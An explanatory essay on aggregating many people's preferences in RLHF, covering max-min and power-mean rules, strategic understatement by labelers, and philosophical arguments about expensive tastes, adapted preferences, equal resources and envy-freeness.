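# Resources, capabilities and envy-freeness as alternatives to satisfaction scores in AI training

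## How satisfaction scores are combined, and how one low score takes over

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of the kind they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its ordinary form, RLHF treats everyone who supplies comparisons as one person with one set of tastes. But people disagree about politics, tone and how long an answer should be. Pluralistic alignment is the field that studies how to train AI systems on the preferences of many people who disagree.

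A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences should shape the system. Most methods give each stakeholder a satisfaction score, a number for how much that stakeholder likes what the system does, and then combine the scores into one training target. If the combining rule favours whoever scores lowest, most of the training effort goes to the stakeholder who is hardest to please or who reports the least satisfaction. Three alternatives replace the score by comparing the resources people get, what they are able to do, or whether any of them envies another. What these alternatives would have to fix depends on where the scores come from.

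### From choices to a reward

Labelers, the people who supply the comparisons, normally put no number on anything. They see a prompt and two responses and pick one. The numbers come from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$ for the labeler, who picks $y$ over $z$ with probability

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

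Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. The developer then trains a separate network, the reward model, to output $r$ for any prompt and response. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

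What the developer wants in the end is a policy: the system's rule for answering, written as a probability for each possible response. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage. This movement is penalised because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those people compared. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without the penalty, the policy drifts towards degenerate answers that happen to score well. The best policy $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$.

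Adding 10 to every reward changes neither the choice probabilities nor the policy. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, and in the policy the extra factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. We therefore don't need to know whether a reward of 0.4 means that the person is happy until there are several labelers, and most of the problems below come from that need.

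### Several people, one target

The simplest way to handle a second labeler is to pool all the comparisons and fit one reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the result the utility of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled comparisons but who may not resemble any of the labelers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested pooling on two groups of simulated users. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, that figure fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

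Pooling people's comparisons can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data, each response wins half of its comparisons against each of the others. A reward model fitted to this data won't favor B, even though B is the only response that leaves nobody with zero.

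We can therefore treat the labelers separately and fit a reward $r_i$ for each stakeholder $i$. The satisfaction score $V_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that stakeholder $i$ gets from policy $\pi$. We then need a rule for combining $V_1, \dots, V_n$ into one number.

The obvious rule is to add them up. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives the standard argument, a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences over gambles fit expected-utility theory. Suppose society's preferences do too, treat everybody symmetrically, and are indifferent between two gambles whenever the individuals are. Then society has to rank options by the sum of individual utilities. (This doesn't help B, as it happens. In the example all three responses add up to the same total.)

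Zhong and colleagues place the sum inside a larger family, the power means. For positive scores and an exponent $p \le 1$,

$$M_p(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the plain average, which ranks policies exactly as the sum does. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. At $p=0$, where one has to take a limit, the formula turns into the geometric mean of the scores, also known as Nash welfare. And as $p$ goes to minus infinity, everything except the lowest score drops out and $\min_i V_i$ is left. Choosing the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible is the max-min rule. Any exponent below 1 is enough to pick B over A and C, at least among policies that don't randomise, which are the only ones Zhong and colleagues consider here. (A coin flip between A and C would give everybody 1/2 on average as well.)

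The mathematics does not determine which exponent $p$ to use. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to $p$. They compute a set of policies that includes a near-best one for every exponent, and let the decision-makers choose from the set.

### Training for whoever scores lowest

The max-min version of RLHF comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who borrowed the egalitarian rule of social choice theory: society should maximise the minimum utility. Their objective is

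$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; V_u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $u$ running over groups of users. The training loop is short. Compute every group's average reward under the current policy, find the group with the lowest, update the policy to raise that group's reward, and start again. Usually nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group, so a preliminary step sorts people out. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models makes that person's choices most probable, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. In their larger experiment every user was in the right group after four rounds.

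The first test of the method used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of users preferred positive sentiment and 20 per cent preferred brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the results. On one dataset, the max-min model beat the untrained one 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. With a pooled reward model trained on data where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. There were only fifty test prompts, so no single gap is strong evidence, but on all three datasets the minority's win rate was at least ten points higher with max-min training than with the pooled reward model.

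These results are decent evidence that max-min training helps a minority that pooling would outweigh. They provide no evidence about labelers with something to gain, because neither experiment included any. A sentiment classifier and a preference for shorter text generated the choices in the small experiment, and GPT-4 generated them in the large one.

Each step of the loop serves only one group, but more recent methods soften this. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares minimum, maximum and average aggregation with an adaptive scheme, treating each country in a large opinion survey as a group. *APPA* (2026), by the same three researchers, develops the scheme further. A group's reward in *APPA* measures how closely the model's predicted survey answers match the group's own, on a scale from 0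 to 1. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards and gives group $g$ a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$, so a group whose average is 0.2 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. Once rewards are nearly equal across groups, the method uses a plain average. The worst-off group ended up as much as 28 per cent better aligned than under averaging, and in most configurations overall alignment was higher than under the minimum rule.

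Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply the same idea one stage earlier, to the collecting of data. Human labels are expensive, so an AI simulator guesses most of people's choices and a limited budget of real labels covers the rest. Each person's score $U_i$ is now the accuracy of the labels standing in for them, namely 1 minus the average squared error. The next real label goes wherever

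$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

is largest (to a close approximation). Here $s_{ij}$ is the expected error that the label would remove, $M$ the number of questions per person, $w_i$ a priority that the developer sets by hand, and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. The exponent $\rho$ plays the part of $p$ above, and when it is negative enough the allocation becomes the max-min one. In their experiments with $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the last factor is about four times as large for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9.

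A person who answers at random scores 0.75 even if the simulator correctly predicts fifty-fifty on every question, because the squared error still averages 1/4. Someone whose answers the simulator always gets right scores 1. The last factor is then three times as large for the person answering at random, whose labels are useless. A smooth weighting like this one, or APPA's, doesn't let a single low score take over completely, but it still directs most of the effort to the low score, whatever the cause.

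### What a labeler gains by halving every score

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two labelers and two responses to show how easily one person can steer the max-min rule. Each response has two features, such as thoroughness and warmth. Response $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response $b$ has (3/4, 0). A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), while labeler 2 cares about both, with weights (1/2, 1/2). For simplicity, the example leaves out the KL penalty and assumes enough data to estimate each labeler's reported weights exactly.

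Suppose labeler 1 now answers as if the weights were (1/2, 0), halving every score.

| Response | Labeler 1, true | Labeler 2, true | Lowest | Labeler 1, halved | Lowest after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | **1/2** | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $b$ | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | **3/8** |

The rule picks $a$ with honest reports and $b$ with the halved report. The switch to $b$ raises labeler 1's true satisfaction from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 3/8. Although the rule is meant to protect the worst-off, labeler 2 ends up worse off than anyone was under honest reports.

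Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cruder lie in their own version, where labeler 1 reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. The halved report is more worrying because it contains no false ranking. Labeler 1 still truthfully ranks $b$ above $a$, and every other pair of responses, and misreports only the strength of those preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method immune to such lies must sometimes do very badly on average welfare.

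Even a small lie can change the outcome. Suppose the policy can randomise between $a$ and $b$, and labeler 1 multiplies all their scores by some $c$ between 1/2 and 1. The max-min policy then gives $b$ with probability $4(1-c)/(1+2c)$, which rises from zero at $c=1$ to one at $c=1/2$. If labeler 1 lowers every score by just 10 per cent, $b$ already has a one-in-seven chance.

Halving their scores backfires for labeler 1 under the sum. The honest totals are 1 for $a$ and 9/8 for $b$, so labeler 1 gets $b$ without lying, whereas halving lowers both totals to 3/4 and produces a tie. Labelers sway a sum by exaggerating their scores rather than understating them, as they would under the minimum. Between the two rules, with honest scores and no randomising, the winner changes at $p=-1$, where $a$ and $b$ tie at 1/2. Any exponent below that selects $a$ and gives labeler 1 a reason to understate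 their scores.

### Three people behind the same data

A labeler who only picks between two responses can halve a score by choosing the less preferred response slightly more often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest labeler 1 picks $b$ over $a$ 56 per cent of the time, because the true gap in reward is 1/4. To report a gap of 1/8 instead, the labeler picks $b$ 53 per cent of the time.

But a careless labeler does this too. Gölz and colleagues write the choice probability as $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ is how consistently their choices follow it, and they assume that $\beta$ is the same for everybody. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and $u$, so someone with true weights (1, 0) and half the usual consistency produces the same comparisons as someone with weights (1/2, 0) and normal consistency. Asking the same question fifty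 times won't distinguish a careless labeler from an understater who keeps randomising at the right rate. Perfect consistency wouldn't help either, because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, choices stop carrying any information about how strong a preference is as they become fully reliable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues recognize this difficulty and reasonably avoid it by assumption. In their model, a strategic labeler first picks false weights and then answers at random, with probabilities set by those weights. They note that letting labelers flip individual answers afterwards would blur the line between manipulation and the correction of noise. The assumption keeps the theorems simple, but it doesn't help a developer who has only the answers.

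*MixDPO* (2026) notes that alignment datasets do not record preference strength and that the usual training objectives assume everyone's preferences are equally strong. Its training method instead estimates a distribution of strengths and gives weakly expressed preferences less influence. A max-min rule treats the same wavering answers as low satisfaction and gives the labeler more influence. These two interpretations can't both be right about the same labeler, and the comparisons don't determine which one is.

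The level of the scores is even harder to determine from choices than their size. Subtracting 1/4 from all of labeler 1's rewards changes no choice probability, so nobody could detect the shift. But labeler 1's scores become 1/4 for $a$ and 1/2 for $b$, the lowest scores become 1/4 for $a$ and 3/8 for $b$, and max-min switches to $b$. The shift doesn't affect which response has the highest sum, because it changes every total by the same amount. For any lower exponent, the developer has to fix the levels by assumption. The two-labeler example assumes that a response with no features is worth zero to everyone. Zhong and colleagues add one constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may produce a different winning policy.

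So take a labeler 1 whose comparisons fit the weights (1/2, 0). At least three different people could have produced them.

One of them really does have those weights, and gets half as much satisfaction as others would from everything the system offers. Philosophers and economists call this an expensive taste, meaning that the person needs more of what is shared to be equally satisfied. Max-min picks $b$, which raises this person's score from 1/4 to 3/8. The rule is working as its designers intended here, and whether such a person has a claim to the extra is a moral question.

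Another person has the weights (1, 0) and strategically understates their satisfaction in every answer, which gains them 1/4. The last person also has the weights (1, 0), but is tired or badly paid, clicks without much attention, and gains the same 1/4 by accident. Labeler 2 loses 1/8 in all three cases.

A policy for dealing with low scores should presumably treat these people differently. Most theorists avoid the question by assuming that two of them don't exist. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, state that their guarantees hold when feedback is non-strategic and follows the assumed choice model. Park, Liu and Kong (2024) are an exception. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, they ask labelers for probabilities instead of picks and use mechanism design, the economics of incentives, to make truthful answers the best strategy.

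### One policy for everybody, or one each

Labeler 1 could hurt labeler 2 only because both had to get the same response. If labeler 1 gets $b$ and labeler 2 gets $a$, they score 3/4 and 1/2, and neither could do better by lying.

The gain from splitting can be large. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, two equally common types of user each value one response at 1 and the other at 0, with opposite preferences. Any shared policy, meaning one that everybody receives, gives an average of 1/2, while separate outputs give 1. They argue that separate outputs are realistic for chatbots with user accounts, where custom instructions and stored memories already provide some information about the user. Their method trains one model that answers differently according to the groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, comparing each group's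 result with the best fixed policy for that group. For the worst-served group, the best fixed policy was 1.08 times as good as what the group got, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignores groups.

A developer can't always give people separate outputs. It may have to choose one default for users it knows nothing about, or one set of rules on what the system refuses to do. Even when outputs are separate, people may still compete for the labels and computing power used to produce them. Satisfying an expensive taste then again leaves less for others, but the loss can now be measured in those resources.

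The three alternatives to the satisfaction score can each mean different things depending on whether stakeholders receive separate outputs or share one policy. Equality of resources gives every stakeholder the same amount of something countable and leaves it up to them how much satisfaction they get from it. With separate outputs, that resource might be labels or computing time per person. A shared policy can't be divided, so the resource would have to be influence over it.

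The capability approach evaluates what people are really able to do or be with the system's help, whether or not they choose to do it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) is one attempt to turn something like this into a training target. It measures each person's power to reach many possible goals, instead of their success at one, and then aggregates across people. This works in principle whether or not people share a policy, since the same answers can leave two people able to do very different things.

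An allocation is envy-free if no stakeholder prefers what another received to what they received themselves. When stakeholders receive separate outputs, an allocation can fail this test, and checking it doesn't require comparing one person's score with another's. But a shared policy always passes because everyone receives the same thing, even if the policy serves one stakeholder perfectly and the rest not at all.

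## Whether a low score is a claim to more

Even if a developer could rule out understatement and carelessness, it would still have to decide which low scores to act on.

Suppose one user of a chatbot is fussy. He gets accurate, clear answers in his own language, but rates nearly all of them 2 out of 10 because he can't stand the prose. Another user asks her questions in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and gets answers too garbled to use, so she also rates them 2. Everybody else gives 7. A max-min rule treats these two users identically, and it would cut everybody else from 7 to 4 if that raised both of them to 3.

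Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, explains why the rule allows such large losses to better-off people. It ranks satisfaction levels of 3 and 2 above levels of 4 and 1, and also above levels of 10 and 1, because it ignores how much the better-off person loses. It also ignores how many people lose. Sen cites a proof that this can't be avoided by giving the worse-off person priority only when a single better-off person stands to lose. If the rule has to rank all options whatever people's satisfaction levels are, and has to compare any two options using only the satisfaction levels in those two, then priority over one person logically implies priority over a billion. So a developer who uses such a rule should be sure that the worst-off person has a claim to more.

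Most people would probably say that the Tigrinya speaker has a claim to more and the fussy user doesn't, but a principle that separates them is surprisingly hard to find. The philosophers who tried to find one were writing about income and welfare (how satisfied a person is or how well the person's life goes), but their arguments apply to ratings with little change.

### Champagne tastes

Many people credit the max-min rule to John Rawls, the political philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives priority to the worst-off. As Sen points out, Rawls measured how well off people are by primary goods rather than satisfaction. Primary goods are things that every rational person is presumed to want, such as rights, opportunities and income. Somebody who needs champagne and caviar to be as satisfied as others are with beer and a sandwich therefore gets no extra income. Rawls's reason is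 that people are responsible for their own ends, since they can adjust what they want to what they can fairly expect.

On this view, the fussy user has no claim to more. Unfortunately, neither does the Tigrinya speaker, at least if the goods we count are things like accounts and message limits. She has the same ones as everybody else, although the thousand messages a month that help most users a lot do almost nothing for her. Sen makes the same objection using a disabled man, whose disability entitles him to neither more nor less under Rawls's principle. Rawls replied that hard cases can distract our moral perception. But Sen argues that needs differ with health, climate, working conditions and even body size, so the problem isn't confined to a few hard cases. He calls it a kind of fetishism to count goods and ignore what they do for the people who have them.

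The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to help disabled people without also giving extra to people who need champagne to be satisfied. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy man writing his will. His children include one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, a poet with humble needs and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he'll leave more to the blind child, which seems right, but he'll also have to leave more to the playboy, which seems wrong. The sculptor's case falls somewhere in between.

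One could amend the principle to equalise welfare except where the difference comes from certain sources, such as a taste in drink. Dworkin considers this and, for the sake of argument, sets aside the objection that nobody can tell which source a difference in welfare comes from. A developer can't set it aside, because a rating of 2 doesn't show what caused it.

In Dworkin's more telling example for ratings, Jack and Jill have equal resources, are equally healthy and get about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack believes that any busy, engaged life is valuable, while Jill has far more demanding standards. When asked how successful their lives are overall, Jack gives a high rating and Jill a low one. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer anything from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about what makes a life good, not in how their lives are going. The fussy user is in Jill's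 position, since he gets what everybody else gets but holds it to a higher standard.

Rescaling each person's ratings to run from the worst they can imagine to the best, as an engineer might first try, doesn't correct for this. Dworkin tries several versions, and none works. Suppose Jack thinks that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, while Jill has no comparable dream. Jack is worse off if we measure against the best life each can imagine, but Jill is worse off again if we measure against a life of no value at all. Who is worse off depends on the reference point, and the ratings give us no basis for choosing one.

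Dworkin thinks we should compare how much people can *reasonably* regret. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking supernatural powers, but people can reasonably regret lacking the powers that most others have, or the share of resources they are entitled to. This separates our two users better than anything so far, because she can reasonably regret not getting the usable answers that other people get, while he can hardly regret, in the same sense, that no chatbot writes well enough for him. But the test works only if we already know what a fair share is, so we can't use satisfaction to define one. Dworkin concludes that equality of welfare, understood as equal success in life, undermines itself. He proposes equal resources instead, using an imaginary auction and insurance against disability.

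In *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, Jeffery Nicholas (1995) objects that Dworkin assumes what he needs to prove. A taste is "expensive" only if we are counting resources, and Nicholas argues that somebody who cares about equal welfare has no reason to count them. Dworkin also describes the extra money as *taken* from others, which presupposes that equal amounts were fair to begin with. This is a fair criticism of Dworkin's vocabulary, but the conflict remains, because under a shared policy other people can lose satisfaction as well as resources. When labeler 1 in the earlier example really had the weaker preferences, max-min made the two labelers equally satisfied by making labeler 2 less satisfied. A believer in equal welfare will say that equality requires this. Dworkin's examples, which don't depend on the word "expensive", are meant to make us doubt that it does.

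Kaplow (2006) points out in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that liking costly things is not enough to make a person's tastes expensive. If one person likes a good that costs \$5 and another likes one that costs \$10 but gets twice the benefit from each unit, the same budget satisfies them equally. Similarly, a user who loves one answer in ten and ignores the rest may be no harder to satisfy than one who mildly likes them all.

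Dworkin is especially interested in people who acquire such a taste on purpose to make their lives better. Kaplow's analysis suggests that a rule favouring low scores would not encourage this. Even if society made everybody's welfare fully equal, a person would gain nothing by becoming harder to please, and they would lose if society compensated them only in part. Similarly, labeler 1 in the two-labeler example gained by pretending to be half as easy to satisfy, but would lose by really becoming so, because their satisfaction would fall from 1/2 to 3/8.

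### Contented people who get too little

Low scores from people who have no claim are only half of the problem. Some people who do have a claim give high scores.

Sen returns to the disabled man, who gets less satisfaction than others from any given income. A rule that maximises total satisfaction may therefore give him less money than others, while a rule that favours the least satisfied gives him more. But he might have a jolly disposition, or have learned to expect little, so that "his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow in the sky". He is then no less satisfied than other people, so the second rule no longer favours him, even though he is just as disabled. Philosophers now call this an adapted preference, meaning that the person has come to want no more than a bad situation offers.

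This would happen in training if a second Tigrinya speaker got the same garbled answers as the first but scored them 8, because no software had ever worked in her language before and she was pleased that this one tried. Under max-min, she would rank above the ordinary user who gives 7, and the developer would take from her before taking from him. The developer could investigate the low scores and discover that one comes from fussiness and another from bad Tigrinya, but it would never find her that way because her score is high.

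Satisfaction can still be useful evidence. Sen rejects only the view that *nothing but* satisfaction matters, and thinks it equally hard to justify the view that it doesn't matter at all. A judgement that considered people's pleasures, but also whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed, would meet his objection. His own remedy is to ask what people are able to do. This means overruling a contented person's opinion of how she is doing, which is uncomfortable, but less so here because anybody who reads Tigrinya can check whether the answers are usable.

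### Tastes that people didn't choose

So far the fussy user's standards have given him no claim to more, but perhaps he can't help having them. In "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Dworkin should have distinguished between disadvantages that people are responsible for and those that they aren't. Cohen thought a taste could be either kind.

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, illustrates the dispute with an example of two men who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry the reverse. Steaks cost £10 and hamburgers £2, so Steve can get at most 10 units, while Harry can buy five hamburgers and get 50. Steve is owed something if we care about equal welfare, but not if we care only about wealth. For Cohen in 1989, Steve's claim depends on how he came to like steak.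 He has a claim if he was brought up on it, but not if he cultivated the taste knowing what it would cost him.

Richard Arneson reached a similar position in the same year, which he called equal opportunity for welfare. He argued that people should have equally good prospects of satisfying their preferences, and that those who then do worse through their own voluntary choices have no further claim. Kaplow notes that under some versions of this idea, people are also responsible for tastes they were born with but *would* have chosen.

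Cohen later made clear that he cared about responsibility for a taste's expense, not for the taste itself. Suppose steak cost £2 when Steve chose to develop a taste for it, and he couldn't have foreseen that the price would rise. He chose the taste but not its expense. Dworkin calls this bad price luck, as opposed to the bad preference luck of having the taste in the first place.

Price luck describes the Tigrinya speaker's situation well. She is unlucky in how much it costs to serve her well, not in speaking Tigrinya. It costs more because there is less text to train on and fewer users share the cost. Kaplow observes that other people's demand can make a taste cheaper when production has economies of scale. If a few hundred million more people wrote in Tigrinya, serving her well would not be unusually expensive.

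On Cohen's original view, whether the fussy user has a claim to more depends on how he acquired his tastes. He has a claim if his parents were copy editors who corrected him as a child, but not if he trained himself to despise plain prose, knowing that it would leave him dissatisfied. This position is coherent, and I suspect many people would accept it about a friend, but a developer would need to know the history of each user's tastes to apply it.

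Dworkin answers that people identify with their tastes and don't regard them as bad luck. Steve doesn't wish that he preferred hamburgers, so he can't reasonably ask others to treat his love of steak as a handicap. If he did wish it, Dworkin would call the taste a craving and allow compensation. By this test, the fussy user gets no compensation as long as he is proud of his standards. But the Tigrinya speaker wouldn't want to exchange her language either, so if it counted as a taste, she would get no compensation too. The best reply on Dworkin's behalf is that her language isn't a taste, because she wants an answer she can use, as everybody does, and only her circumstances are different.

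Cohen reversed the argument in "Expensive Taste Rides Again", an essay in *Dworkin and his critics*. If people identify with a taste because they judge its object to be valuable, then asking them to give it up is asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Cohen therefore treats identification as a reason to compensate people, even for tastes they chose to develop. Compensation still depends on choice only for "brute" tastes, which involve no such judgement, such as his own liking for Diet Coke.

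This helps the Tigrinya speaker without reclassifying her language. But it also helps a fussy user who sincerely believes that bad prose corrupts thought, and Knight shows that it's hard to limit the help to such cases, because almost any taste that a person chose to acquire goes back to some value judgement. Even somebody who picks drinks by rolling dice, and so acquires a taste for Diet Coke, is acting on a belief that this is a good way to live. If hardly any chosen tastes are brute, Cohen's view comes close to the plain equality of welfare it was supposed to replace. Knight suggests treating value judgements as factors that may reduce a person's responsibility, which would at least allow for degrees of responsibility.

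### What people judge fair

These arguments all appeal to intuitions about cases, so it matters what people other than philosophers think. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares language models' answers to a ten-problem questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe (2007) with the answers people had given. In each problem, respondents see a table of how much two or three people value several indivisible goods, and say which allocation is fairest. Some problems also include a little money to divide. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all several generations old now.

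In one problem, equal satisfaction and envy-freeness lead to different divisions. Three people each get one good, which they value at 45, 40 and 45 respectively, and 5 units of money are left. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone's satisfaction to 45, but the third person values the first person's good at 50 and so envies them. Giving the money to the third person removes the envy and leaves satisfaction at 45, 40 and 50. Of the human respondents, 55 per cent chose the division with equal satisfaction and 13 per cent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose equal satisfaction 8 times in 100, Gemini twice, and the other two models never.

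Without money the results are closer. In one problem, 26 per cent of people chose equal satisfaction and as many chose an envy-free division that was also efficient. In another, 33 per cent gave each of the three people 45, while 28 per cent chose an envy-free division that was better for all three, giving them 48, 60 and 52. A further 18 per cent chose another envy-free division. Equality was less popular in a larger problem, where half chose a division worth 52, 48 and 51 and only 9 per cent chose 45 each.

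Across all ten problems, 44 per cent of human answers were envy-free and 31 per cent made satisfaction as equal as possible. Hosseini and Khanna warn against concluding that people care more about envy, because a problem usually has many more envy-free divisions than equal ones. The larger problem has 28 envy-free divisions and one that is perfectly equal. The models produced equal divisions in 7 to 9 per cent of their answers. But when GPT-4o could pick from a short menu instead of working out a division itself, it picked the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of the five problems tested. Its earlier answers may therefore be due more to difficulty finding equal divisions than to a preference for other ones.

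These figures support the satisfaction measure, but not for people like the fussy user, because nobody in the questionnaire is harder to please overall. In nine of the ten problems, each person's values for the goods add up to 100, and in the tenth one person's add up to 99. The questionnaire also gives no reason why somebody values a good less, so it can't show whether respondents would treat bad luck differently from high standards.

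A newer audit, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), asks people about their own shares. Each of 150 participants judged ten divisions of pirate treasure among four pirates, either by saying whether their share was acceptable or by deciding whether to swap it. Seven language models answered the same questions. People accepted 81 per cent of envy-free shares and 66 per cent of proportional ones, meaning shares worth at least a quarter of the treasure to the person judging. For three weaker standards, the rate was 39 to 48 per cent. The models' acceptance rates differed more between standards. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share, 47 per cent of proportional ones and under 5 per cent of the rest.

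The audit did not test equal satisfaction as a standard, so it can't show whether people prefer equal satisfaction to envy-freeness. Its results do hint that people care how satisfied others are. Participants accepted 58 per cent of shares when they knew only their own values, but 47 per cent when they could also see how much the other pirates valued both their own shares and the participant's. Each version of the experiment had only about thirty people, so this gap is only tentative evidence. When a swap would benefit another pirate but leave the participant worse off, people made it 17 per cent of the time, while six of the seven models never did.

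The judgements that favour a satisfaction score are about people whose low satisfaction nobody blames on their standards. Most respondents gave the spare money to the person at 40, who envied no one and whom a test for envy would have overlooked. A rule that favours the least satisfied also helps Sen's disabled man before he cheers up, whereas equal primary goods do nothing for him. Cohen would add people whose tastes became expensive through bad luck. The first Tigrinya speaker's low score also reflects a real problem, although a developer would have to look at the answers to know that.

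## Giving each stakeholder an equal budget of resources

A developer who trains on satisfaction scores has to work out why a score is low. A developer who gives everyone an equal budget doesn't, because nobody's budget depends on their score. The fussy user gets the same budget as everyone else, and so does the contented Tigrinya speaker, who lost out under max-min because she gave garbled answers an 8.

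Giving stakeholders equal budgets requires something that can be divided among them. The division is simplest when each stakeholder receives separate outputs, for instance from a copy of the model that the developer has fine-tuned (trained a little further) for them. Dividing influence over one shared policy requires quite different methods.

### What to count

Expert labelling time is an obvious resource to divide equally. An hour that a lawyer spends comparing answers about tenancy law can't be spent on anything else, and mostly benefits people who ask about tenancy law. Ding and colleagues already divide a fixed stock of human labels, although their formula favours people with low scores. Computing power for fine-tuning is even easier to count, in hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. Users probably notice access most, such as a message limit or the use of a larger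 model, but more messages don't help somebody who can't use the answers.

Space in a rulebook is more awkward to divide. Some developers train the model on a document describing how it should behave, so they could reserve 500 words of it for each stakeholder. But 500 words can hold one sweeping prohibition or twenty small requests about formatting. If everybody uses the same model, each stakeholder's rules also apply to everyone else, so dividing the space means dividing influence over a shared policy. There is hardly anything to divide if everybody has their own model, because each rulebook can be any length.

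A budget therefore only makes sense for things that can run out. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of resource allocation for reward, which can't run out. It treats reward as an infinite resource and drops the limit on the total. Each pair of responses in the training data receives the gap between the reward of the preferred response and that of the rejected one, and training favours similar gaps across the data. The aim is to stop reward models from favouring, say, long answers or one category of prompt. This may well produce better reward models, but it doesn't allocate anything to people.

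Most stakeholders will need several resources at once, so the developer needs an exchange rate between those resources. In *Political Egalitarianism*, Heath (2008) asks whether somebody with \$100,000 more lifetime income than a neighbour, but two years less life expectancy, is better or worse off. People disagree, so any rate an official picks will favour those who share the official's values. The same is true if a developer decides that an hour of a doctor's time is worth ten hours on a GPU. An auction instead lets the rate depend on what all the stakeholders want.

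### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island that doesn't have enough of everything for everyone. Identical bundles would suit hardly anybody, so each survivor instead gets 100 clamshells, which can be used only to bid on the island's resources. An auctioneer names a price for every lot, and the survivors say what they would buy. The auctioneer then raises the price of lots that too many people want and lowers the price of lots that nobody wants. Anyone can ask for smaller lots. The auction ends when supply matches demand and nobody wants to run it again.

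The result is envy-free, which Dworkin calls passing the envy test. The test does not concern the emotion of envy. The economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian had already developed the idea, according to the *Editors' Note* to Varian's review of Dworkin.

Dworkin also wants the lots to be as unprocessed as possible, so people can fit them to their own plans. Heath cites Dworkin's examples of iron ore instead of steel and undeveloped land instead of wheat fields. In AI training this would mean auctioning an expert's hours instead of finished sets of labels, and letting each stakeholder decide which answers the expert looks at.

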